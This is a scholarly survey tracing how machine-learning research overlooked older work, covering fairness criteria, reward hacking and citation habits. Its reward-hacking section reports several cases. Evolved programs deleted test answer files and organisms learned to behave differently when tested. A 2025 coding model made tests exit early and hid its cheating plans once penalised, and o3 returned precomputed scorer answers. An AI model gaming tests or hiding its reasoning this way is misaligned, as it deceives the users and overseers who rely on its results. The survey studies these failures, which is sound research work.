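The later authors did recognize that fairness involves value judgments. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend any criterion, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Hardt and colleagues said that meeting their criterion should not count as proof of fairness. Citing the testing literature on these points could have saved them some effort, but their conclusions would probably have been the same.

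Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a more general result than the testers had. Darlington's result was about correlations, and its link to the modern criteria depends on the variables being normally distributed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed nothing about the distribution or how the scores are produced, so their theorem applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. They also proved that a tool cannot meet all three conditions, even approximately, unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

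Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts the output of a finished model without retraining it, and needs only the score, the group and the outcome. They tried it on 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and estimated how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each of four rules. The lender would keep 99.3% with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. Cole had defined the same criterion 43 years earlier, but Hardt's 2016 paper showed lenders how to apply it to an existing model and roughly how much profit they would lose.

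### Reassessments in 2026

Papers on fairness in machine learning now sometimes cite the educational testing research directly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), on the limits of fairness criteria, cites Thorndike's 1971 paper and Petersen and Novick's from 1976.

Hutchinson and Mitchell also pointed out that machine learning had no equivalent of differential item functioning, and suggested checking a model's input features the way testers check questions. *FairTree* (2026) presents a model-auditing method that resembles a testers' tool for finding groups of people for whom a question's difficulty changes.

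Testing researchers have also taken an interest in machine learning. One of them, Ying Cheng, published a comparison of the two fields in *Psychometrika* in 2026. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, praises Cheng for covering the whole process of testing, from writing the questions to using the results, where earlier comparisons had concentrated on the final selection. A model that meets equalized odds can still be unfair if the scores it learned from came from a badly designed test.

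Suk's main criticism is that nearly every criterion in both fields can reveal a gap between groups but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. Suk proposes drawing a diagram of causes. A difference is legitimate if group membership affects an answer only through ability, and it is bias if group membership affects the answer directly. This method works only if the diagram is right, and people still have to decide which causes are legitimate.

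The problem Suk describes dates back at least to 1961, when Anne Anastasi wrote that no test score can reveal the origin of the behaviour it reflects. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar result in 2016, apparently without knowing of Anastasi's remark. They constructed two situations with different causes, in which fairness might call for different decisions, and showed that no check based only on group, score and outcome could tell the two situations apart.

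## Reward functions that reward the wrong thing

Thorndike warned in 1971 that criteria for fair selection assume the measured outcome is the right one. The same assumption causes problems in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called the *agent* tries actions, receives numbers called *rewards*, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The designer chooses rewards to represent what she wants. In *reward hacking*, the agent earns high rewards by behaving in a way she did not want.

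Reward hacking became a standard topic in safety research after 2016. By then, management scholars and economists had been describing the same problem in people for about forty years. Machine learning researchers had also seen it in their own programs, and three of them had proved how to avoid one common form.

### Measures and targets

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates an article first published in 1975. It starts from the observation that monkeys, rats and people all try to find out which activities bring rewards, then do those things, or pretend to, and often neglect everything else. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research will get research. The journal that printed the update called the article a classic and noted that it was still widely reprinted, so management scholars had not neglected it.

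Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy. When two quantities move together, a central bank may try to control one through the other, but the relationship tends to break down once the bank relies on it. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Eurisko's fleet

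On the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of a war game called Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to pick a national champion. They designed fleets of spaceships under hundreds of pages of rules and a budget of one trillion credits (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). The computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a fleet he had designed with Eurisko, a program that applied rules of thumb to a problem and also revised the rules themselves. Lenat (1983) lists fleet design as one of eight subjects he tried the program on.

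Lenat's bizarre-looking fleet won. The organisers were displeased and changed the rules to close the loopholes, but Lenat won again in 1982. In a draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) remarks that "Rocks" had won the first year's tournaments instead of the sleek "Star Destroyers" many had expected. Some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

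People often overstate this as a story about a machine that outwitted its makers. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the winning design and Eurisko with 40%, according to *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum discussion that suggests even 40% may have been generous. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so another entrant had apparently found much the same weakness. The fleet defeated the intentions of the people who wrote the game's rules, but it did what Lenat wanted, which was to win.

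An incident in Eurisko fits the definition of reward hacking better. The program scored each rule of thumb for its worth and raised the score when the rule led to valuable discoveries. Johnson reports that Lenat once noticed a new rule whose score kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Safety researchers did not forget Eurisko, but they remembered it for other reasons. LessWrong, a forum that many of them read, introduces it as one of the first programs to improve itself and says that it has "enjoyed legendary status". Nobody outside could examine the code until after Lenat's death in 2023. (One proposal for finding more cases like this is to search technical papers for safety findings that their authors did not intend.)

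### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. An agent rewarded only on arrival may take a very long time to get there by luck, so they used *shaping*, an idea from behavioural psychology, and gave the agent extra rewards along the way. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on each approach.

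A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), so if it returns to *s*, it loses whatever extra reward it gained since leaving.

Suppose the bicycle can ride round a loop of four places, A, B, C and D, which are 4, 3, 2 and 3 steps from the goal, and the potential of each place is minus its distance from the goal.

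| Move | Distance to goal | +1 for approaching, 0 for retreating | Difference of potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 to 3 | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 3 to 2 | +1 | +1 |
| C to D | 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D to A | 3 to 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 4 to 4 | **+2** | **0** |

Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the ride. Under the first scheme, riding straight from A to the goal earns 4 + 10 = 14. Eight laps earn 16, and the rider can keep adding laps. Under the second scheme, the straight ride still earns 14, but any number of laps earns nothing.

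The same thing happens on every loop. Along a path through the states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*T*</sub>, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] + [Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)] + … + [Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*T*−1</sub>)] = Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a loop the first and last states are the same, so the total is zero. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, all complete paths from the same start receive the same total, and the extra rewards cannot change which path is best.

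Many reinforcement learning systems discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The extra reward then has to be γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for the terms to cancel as before. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged if the designer doesn't know how the agent's actions will change its state.

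This theorem had itself appeared before. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, traces it to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who called it the transformation method. The notes say that Ng's group "re-established" it. It is unclear whether the group knew of Porteus's work, but they added the converse and knew why reinforcement learning needed the result.

The theorem guarantees that the extra rewards do no harm, but it assumes that the original reward was right. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that an agent with potential-based rewards learns exactly as it would if the designer had put the same potentials into its initial estimates of how good each action is. The extra rewards therefore give the agent a head start, but they do not correct a badly chosen goal.

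### Thirty-two anecdotes

Researchers in *digital evolution* had seen many more cases. They generate a population of programs or designs, score each with a *fitness function*, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. They had published few of their stories before Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists. The team received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

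In 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of walking, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. In another project, a program called GenProg repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scored each version by how many tests it passed. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, so GenProg had the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another test compared the output with correct answers stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the file, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

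Fixing the fitness function often led to another hack. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high their lowest block rose, and got long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Something similar happened when physicists asked William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

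Charles Ofria's case resembles a current worry that language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Ofria wanted to remove any digital organism that had mutated to copy itself faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to do their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by comparing running organisms with their ancestors.

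Lehman and colleagues explain that little of this reached the literature because researchers saw these results as obstacles. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the rerun, and the original result became a funny story for conference talks. Even an outsider who knew the term "misspecified fitness functions" would have found little by searching for it.

One exception dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero. Feldt drew on this to propose using evolution to find bugs in software, and later researchers counted the proposal among the important early works of a new field.

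The collection can't show how often reward hacking occurred, because contributors sent in their best stories. Lehman and colleagues still think that the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. The accounts of failed repairs may be more useful than the individual hacks, since they show that correcting one measure at a time can fail repeatedly.

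### A safety problem in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) sets out five research problems, including avoiding reward hacking. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the grounds that good cleaners use more of them, it may pour bleach down the drain. The paper lists six general causes of such failures, including sensors that show only part of the world, bugs in complicated systems, and rewards that the agent can physically tamper with.

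"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" anticipates the objection that each case of reward hacking is just one designer's mistake. It answers that similar failures in different settings suggest common causes, which researchers could study and perhaps remove. It proposes remedies including capping the reward, combining several different rewards, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm if an agent exploits them.

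Amodei and colleagues cite 170 works, including Goodhart and a 2002 paper on an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio, picking up signals from a nearby computer. They also cite a 2011 theoretical paper on agents that can distort their own perceptions to make the reward look high. So they knew that reward hacking happened, and said so. They do not cite Kerr, Lenat, the bicycle or Ng's theorem, although they do cite a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on a related subject.

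At least one co-author of *Concrete Problems*, John Schulman, knew the reward-shaping theorem. He had used and cited it in a 2015 paper on training simulated robots, which *Concrete Problems* cites for something else. The omission is therefore a missing citation rather than a rediscovery. *Concrete Problems* did state that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives than on its other problems, and it described research on reward hacking as mostly theoretical. Readers who accepted this would not have looked for earlier experiments such as the one with the bicycle.

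OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), co-written by Dario Amodei, followed in December. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players. The post mentions no earlier research except *Concrete Problems*.

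The boat example clearly resembles the bicycle one, and DeepMind (2020) later connected it to Ng's theorem. DeepMind treats the targets as shaping rewards and explains that such rewards can change the best behaviour if they are not potential-based. Because the targets reappear, the boat can return to the same state with more points than before, which could not happen if the rewards were differences of potentials.

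That explanation is right about the loop but makes the remedy sound easier than it was. Ng's method adds rewards to a main reward that already expresses the goal. CoastRunners did not directly reward progress round the course, so OpenAI would have had to write that reward itself, and it had assumed that the score would be good enough. The bicycle paper could have given OpenAI a simple check to run before training, which was to look for a loop the agent could repeat to keep collecting reward. It is unclear whether Amodei or his co-author on the post knew the paper. Amodei had co-written a long discussion of reward hacking six months earlier and still did not anticipate the problem, so one more example might not have helped.

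### What the later work added

By 2022 researchers were citing both the old cases and the theorem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites Ng's paper. Another version, titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, calls it "well known" that optimising a stand-in can go wrong, and gives the boat and the evolved radio as examples. The two titles use different names for the same problem, which DeepMind's researchers call "specification gaming" and people in digital evolution called a misspecified fitness function.

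The paper adds a definition, and results about it, that have no counterpart in Kerr or the bicycle paper. A stand-in reward is *unhackable* if no change of behaviour that raises it can lower the true reward. If the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a stand-in is unhackable only when it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. If the agent can choose only among a finite number of behaviours, useful unhackable stand-ins always exist.

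Researchers also began to measure how reward hacking changes as agents get better at optimising. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once ability passed a threshold.

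The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied rewards that a model learns from human judgements, one of the remedies OpenAI had suggested after the boat race. They had a large model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that the imitation rated highest. If *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from the original ones, the large model's rating changed roughly as

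*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the imitation. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the rating rises to 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10. Goodhart had warned that a measure would fail under pressure. This curve shows how much pressure it can take.

Leading language models have since repeated some of these earlier exploits. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to make the test program exit early, so that the tests counted as passed. When OpenAI also penalised the model for planning such cheats in its written reasoning, the model learned to cheat without writing the plan down. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program faster, instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. Both cases resemble GenProg's exploits, but these models do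 useful work for many people, who may never check how the tests came to pass.

### Contracts and incentives

Economists have a large theory of how to pay workers whose work the employer can only partly observe. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between making parts, which the employer can count, and maintaining the machines, which she can't check. She asks him to spend five hours on each. On a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he splits his time, so he does as she asks. If she pays him even a small bonus per part, he earns more by spending all ten hours on parts. It may therefore be best to pay no bonus, even though the count of parts is perfectly accurate.

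Neither *Concrete Problems* nor the post on the boat race cites this work, though it was well known by then. Holmström shared the economics Nobel in October 2016, between the two publications. Some safety researchers took up the economics soon afterwards. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that can't cover every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites, modelled an employer who cares about many things and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. When resources are limited, the agent can keep raising its reward by taking resources from everything the reward omits. The paper gives conditions under which this eventually makes the employer worse off without limit, and finds that letting her revise the reward as the agent works can help.

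The older theory does not carry over directly to AI. Holmström and Milgrom's employer can pay a fixed wage because the worker has habits and a conscience and will do a reasonable job without a bonus, but an agent that learns only from rewards learns nothing from a constant reward. Economists also study how payment can weaken people's own interest in a task, and it is far from clear that trained programs have an equivalent. Courts and customs fill the gaps in human contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need some substitute for them.

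## How citation habits affect older work

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not cite the bicycle experiment or the theorem that showed how to avoid the experiment's fault. Such omissions would be unsurprising if researchers mostly read and cite recent papers. Several groups have studied this by measuring *citation age*, the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. A 2016 paper that cites one work from 2014 and another from 2006 has citation ages of 2 and 10, and a mean of 6. In AI the mean fell sharply after about 2014. Researchers disagree about whether it fell because the field was forgetting older work or merely because the field was growing.

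### Citation ages in AI and other fields

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) checked the dates of all the works cited in about 71,500 papers from the main NLP archive. NLP papers cited increasingly older work from 1990 to 2014, apart from a dip around 2000. The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old was about 30% by 2014, then fell to a historical low of about 17.5% by 2021.

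Reference lists grew by 42% over those seven years, so the number of old papers on a typical list fell less than their share did. A list of 20 references in 2014 would have had about six old papers, and the equivalent list of 28 in 2021 about five.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared NLP with other fields, using about 300,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022 in 15 subject categories. Mean citation age fell from 10.9 to 6.15 years in NLP and from 10.91 to 7.61 in machine learning. It rose from 14.93 to 17.17 in the analysis of partial differential equations, a branch of mathematics.

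Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled a database of about 240 million papers, covering 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, and found a wider turn towards recent work. In NLP, the share of citations to work more than ten years old fell by 12.8% from its 2015 peak. In machine learning it fell by 5.5% from its peak, and the average across the 20 fields fell by 2.2% from a 2019 peak. The paper's abstract describes the first two figures as falls in citation age instead. In mathematics, the share of older citations had been falling since 2017, which conflicts with Nguyen and Eger's result, though they studied only one branch of mathematics and used a different database.

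Papers on some newer topics cite even more recent work. For *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) searched for papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and on evaluation metrics, which score similar text to measure its quality. In 2025 the mean citation age was 3.6 years for reward models and 5.0 for metrics. Current kinds of reward models became popular only around 2020, so there is little old work under that name to cite.

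### What growth alone would produce

Nguyen and Eger think the fall may be a "natural" response to growth. If most of a field's papers are new, most of its citations will go to new papers.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the number of papers published each year grows exponentially at rate *g*, and authors spread their citations evenly over all earlier papers. The number of papers of age *a* is then proportional to e<sup>−*ga*</sup>, and the mean citation age is

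∫ *a* e<sup>−*ga*</sup> d*a* / ∫ e<sup>−*ga*</sup> d*a* = 1/*g*,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. If output doubles every two years, *g* is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, and the mean is 2.9 years. If output doubles every seven years, the mean is about 10. A field that speeds up will therefore cite younger work even if nobody's reading habits change.

Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*, analysed a more general version, in which "older items are crowded out by the more numerous newer ones". They tested it on 30 papers from 2016 in each of four fields, and its predictions of mean citation age were all within a year of the actual mean. This was an easy test because they ignored references from before 2006, so every age lay between 0 and 10, and almost any even spread would have given a mean of about 5.

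The last column below is 1/*g*, where *g* comes from the growth in Nguyen and Eger's paper counts between 2013 and 2022.

| Field | Papers posted in 2013 | Papers posted in 2022 | Mean citation age in 2022 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 219 | 7,133 | 6.15 | 2.6 |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 5.93 | 2.9 |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 7.61 | 3.0 |
| Algorithms and data structures | 704 | 1,237 | 14.23 | 16.0 |
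| Partial differential equations | 2,211 | 3,952 | 17.17 | 15.5 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 4,642 | 5,174 | 13.66 | 83 |

The model separates the fast-growing fields from the slow ones, but for AI it predicts even younger reference lists than the real ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the counts, which exaggerate growth because more researchers began posting their papers online. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same period. Using that growth rate, the model predicts a reference age of 5.5 years for NLP, fairly close to the actual 6.15.

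The prediction for particle physics is absurd because the formula assumes steady growth for far longer than the field has existed. The same assumption matters for AI. If AI grew more slowly before 2013, the papers available to cite in 2022 were older than the formula implies, and citing them evenly would have given a mean age above 1/*g*. So the table doesn't rule out that AI researchers also prefer new work for its own sake. The model also leaves out citations to other fields and treats all papers as equally worth citing, although some are soon out of date.

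Growth also doesn't easily explain why citation ages rose before 2014. *Back to the past* (2016) discusses a Google Scholar study that found the same rise across most of science between 1990 and 2013. Science did not appear to be growing more slowly, so something else had to be causing the rise. The Google Scholar team credited online search, which made old papers easier to find.

Wahle and colleagues reject the growth explanation because the decline persisted after they controlled for the number of papers. They did this by dividing mean citation age by the logarithm of a field's annual output. This control doesn't test the explanation, because in the growth model citation age depends on how fast output grows, not on how large it is. If a field grew steadily from 1,000 to 8,000 papers a year while its citation age stayed at 5 years, the adjusted figure would drop by 23% even though the field's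 citation habits hadn't changed. Their finding that the humanities, psychology and sociology have also turned to newer work is a better argument against the growth explanation, unless output growth in those fields sped up at the same time.

Researchers also have incentives to cite recent papers. According to *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), reviewers gave papers with older references lower marks for empirical novelty. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that industry-funded papers at ten AI conferences cited newer work than papers without funding. Both results are correlations. For example, a paper on a new topic will tend to have newer references and also look more novel.

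Mathematics may soon provide a better test of whether growth in a field's output drives citation age. Contaldi (2026) reports that the number of mathematics papers on arXiv grew by 7.3% a year from 2022 to late 2025, then more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, after the release of AI models that can work unaided for long periods. If growth does drive citation age, the mean age of citations in mathematics should begin to fall. However, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that language models cite older and more famous work than people do, so the result will be hard to interpret if AI also chooses the references.

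### Why a low citation age is weak evidence of neglect

Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant, good work from the past. They add that nobody can measure it directly, because only experts can judge what is relevant and good. Citation age is an indirect measure, and the growth model shows that it can be misleading.

A field of 1,000 papers that doubles in size every two years initially produces about 350 new papers a year. If each cites 30 earlier papers, spread evenly across the field, every existing paper gets about ten citations a year. Ten years later the field has 32,000 papers, and each still gets about ten citations a year. The mean citation age stays under three years throughout, even though the oldest papers are cited as often as before.

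The same example also shows how growth can do harm. The chance that a given new paper cites a given old one falls from 3% to about 0.1% in ten years. A rediscovery needs only one team that has missed the earlier work, and such teams become more common as the field grows, even if everyone reads as much as before.

Testing older work on a new problem gives better evidence than counting the ages of citations, because it shows whether the older work would have helped. Gehrmann did this with a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better of two translations. The benchmark's creators had found that models struggled with hard cases and concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann ran one from 2022 with 550 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. On translations from English into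 Chinese, it scored 86%, against 80% for the best large model the creators had tested. It did much worse on translations from Chinese into English, scoring 59% against 77%. The older work would therefore have helped with part of the problem.

### How citations concentrate on a few papers

The model's least realistic assumption is that citations are spread evenly. In practice a few papers get a large share of them, partly because authors copy references from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, traced this copying through misprints. Of about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Two people who each get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong are very unlikely to make the same error by chance, so nearly all the repeats must be copies.

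At most 45 of the 196 (23%) could have made their own mistake while working from the original. After allowing for people who introduced a new misprint while copying, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. This estimate goes well beyond the evidence, because someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another reference list to save typing, though Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this rare. Estimates of copying also vary. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later paper by the same pair, describes a study of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book got wrong. Only 23% repeated the book's error, though some of the others may have copied from a third source.

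Copying references gives famous papers an advantage. Someone who picks up references from other people's lists is ten times as likely to come across a paper that appears on 100 lists as one that appears on ten. Price called this process cumulative advantage. Omissions spread the same way, because a paper missing from the lists people copy will be missing from theirs too.

The most-cited papers seem to receive a larger share of citations in larger fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half a little over 20%.

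The most-cited papers are also harder to displace in larger subjects. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next. They predict a correlation of 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer. Papers that reach the top 0.1% take a median of nine years to do so in a small subject and less than one year in a very large one, so papers in very large subjects now rarely become known slowly through word of mouth.

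Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why researchers cite the classics more as their subject grows. Readers with too many papers to get through judge new work by its relation to a few well-known ones, and new ideas that arrive together compete for attention. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. For instance, subjects usually get older as they grow, and a mature subject may settle on its classics for good reasons. Size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, and veteran researchers also cited the classics more as their subject grew, so the pattern isn't just a habit of newcomers.

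### Papers recognised late

Some papers escape this fate after decades. Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, call them "sleeping beauties". Earlier studies chose a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, which made the count depend on the thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these with a single score. Let *c*<sub>*t*</sub> be a paper's citations in its *t*-th year and *t*<sub>m</sub> the year in which it gets the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak, and let ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> be its height in year *t*. The "beauty coefficient" is

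*B* = Σ (ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / max(1, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>),

summed from year 0 to *t*<sub>m</sub>. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows the line exactly and scores 0. One with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 falls short of the line by 2, 4 and 6 in the middle years and scores 12. Longer sleep and a higher peak both raise the score.

Ke and colleagues computed *B* for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. The scores ranged from low to very high, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Extreme cases were far more common than chance would produce. When the team randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping their order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722. A simulation of cumulative advantage did not produce such high scores either. But late recognition is uncommon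 for any one paper. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which does use thresholds, puts the chance at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

Papers that gained recognition after long neglect were cited mostly in other disciplines. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject.

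A late burst of citations doesn't always mean that people had neglected the idea. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, is sixth on the list. Its citations rose sharply in 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades. The measure also misses the worst cases of neglect. If a second team rediscovers a result and gets the credit, the original paper may never get a late burst of citations, and its score stays low.

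### How well this fits the seven cases

If a preference for recent work explained the omissions, the missing papers should have been old. Many were not.

| Case | Paper left out | Later paper | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | 9 |
| Similarity of networks | Smilde and colleagues, 2009 | Kornblith and colleagues, 2019 | 10 |
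| Probing | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Burns and colleagues, 2022 | 3 |
| Superposition | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | 1 |
| Fairness criteria | Darlington, 1971 | Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016 | 45 |
| Reward hacking | Ng and colleagues, 1999 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 17 |

Several of the later teams also cited work much older than the papers they missed. Elhage's group cited papers from 1989 and 1997 but not the relevant one from the previous year, and Kornblith's group cited a 1951 report. It is therefore very unlikely that these teams missed the papers because of their age. Age may explain the omissions in fairness research, where the gap was longest.

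A decline in citing older work also doesn't fit the timing of the omissions in research on adversarial examples. Szegedy's group wrote in 2013 and Goodfellow's in 2014, when NLP papers were citing older work than they had for decades and the decline in citing older work in AI had barely begun. Deep learning was also still a small field, so the crowding that Chu and Evans describe is unlikely to explain the first omission.

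Copying and cumulative advantage better explain what happened next. Once deep-learning papers had credited Szegedy's group with discovering adversarial examples, later papers and surveys mostly did the same. The popular guide that credited activation patching to the ROME paper could have spread its mistake in a similar way. This explanation is only plausible, because nobody has traced these credits from one reference list to the next, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did with misprints. Not every omission lasted. *Toy Models* left out earlier work on sparse coding, but many of the researchers who wrote it cited that work a year later.

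The fairness criteria come closest to a sleeping beauty, since readers in another discipline took them up after four decades. Ke's data end in 2011, before this happened.

Citation habits explain least about the defences that failed against adaptive attacks, because several of the people who designed them already knew the lesson.

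## Publication venues, separate communities and surges of attention

Researchers can miss even a recent paper if it appears somewhere they don't look. In most of the cases where a later paper left out relevant earlier work, the two had appeared in different kinds of places:

| Case | Where the earlier paper appeared | Where the later paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | KDD, a data-mining conference | ICLR, a deep-learning conference |
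| Similarity of networks | *Bioinformatics*, a biology journal | ICML, a general machine learning conference |
| Probing | EMNLP, an NLP conference | ICLR |
| Superposition | A workshop at NAACL, another NLP conference | Anthropic's own website |
| Fairness criteria | *Journal of Educational Measurement* | ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science |
| Reward hacking | ICML | arXiv, as a preprint |

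The exception is Ng's reward-shaping theorem, which was published at one of machine learning's main conferences, and which at least one co-author of *Concrete Problems* already knew. In the other five cases, the later researchers would have had to read outside their own research community. This doesn't prove that the venues caused the omissions, because researchers who publish in different venues usually also have different colleagues, questions and vocabulary.

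### Who cites whom

Machine learning researchers gave much more attention to computer vision than to language processing, although anyone can read the papers of ACL, the main association for language-processing research, free online. In a 2021 blog post, *Against Monodomainism*, Naomi Saphra reported searching the papers of ICML 2020 and finding that 541 cited the vision conference CVPR and 169 cited any ACL conference. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that ICML accepted 1,080 papers that year, so about half cited CVPR and about a sixth cited ACL.

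Saphra also found 264 papers that mentioned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and only 16 that mentioned either of two standard text collections. These figures are rough because they come from Google Scholar keyword searches, but search errors are unlikely to explain such wide gaps. Someone who learned machine learning from these conferences would have seen plenty of work on interpreting image classifiers and very little on probing language models.

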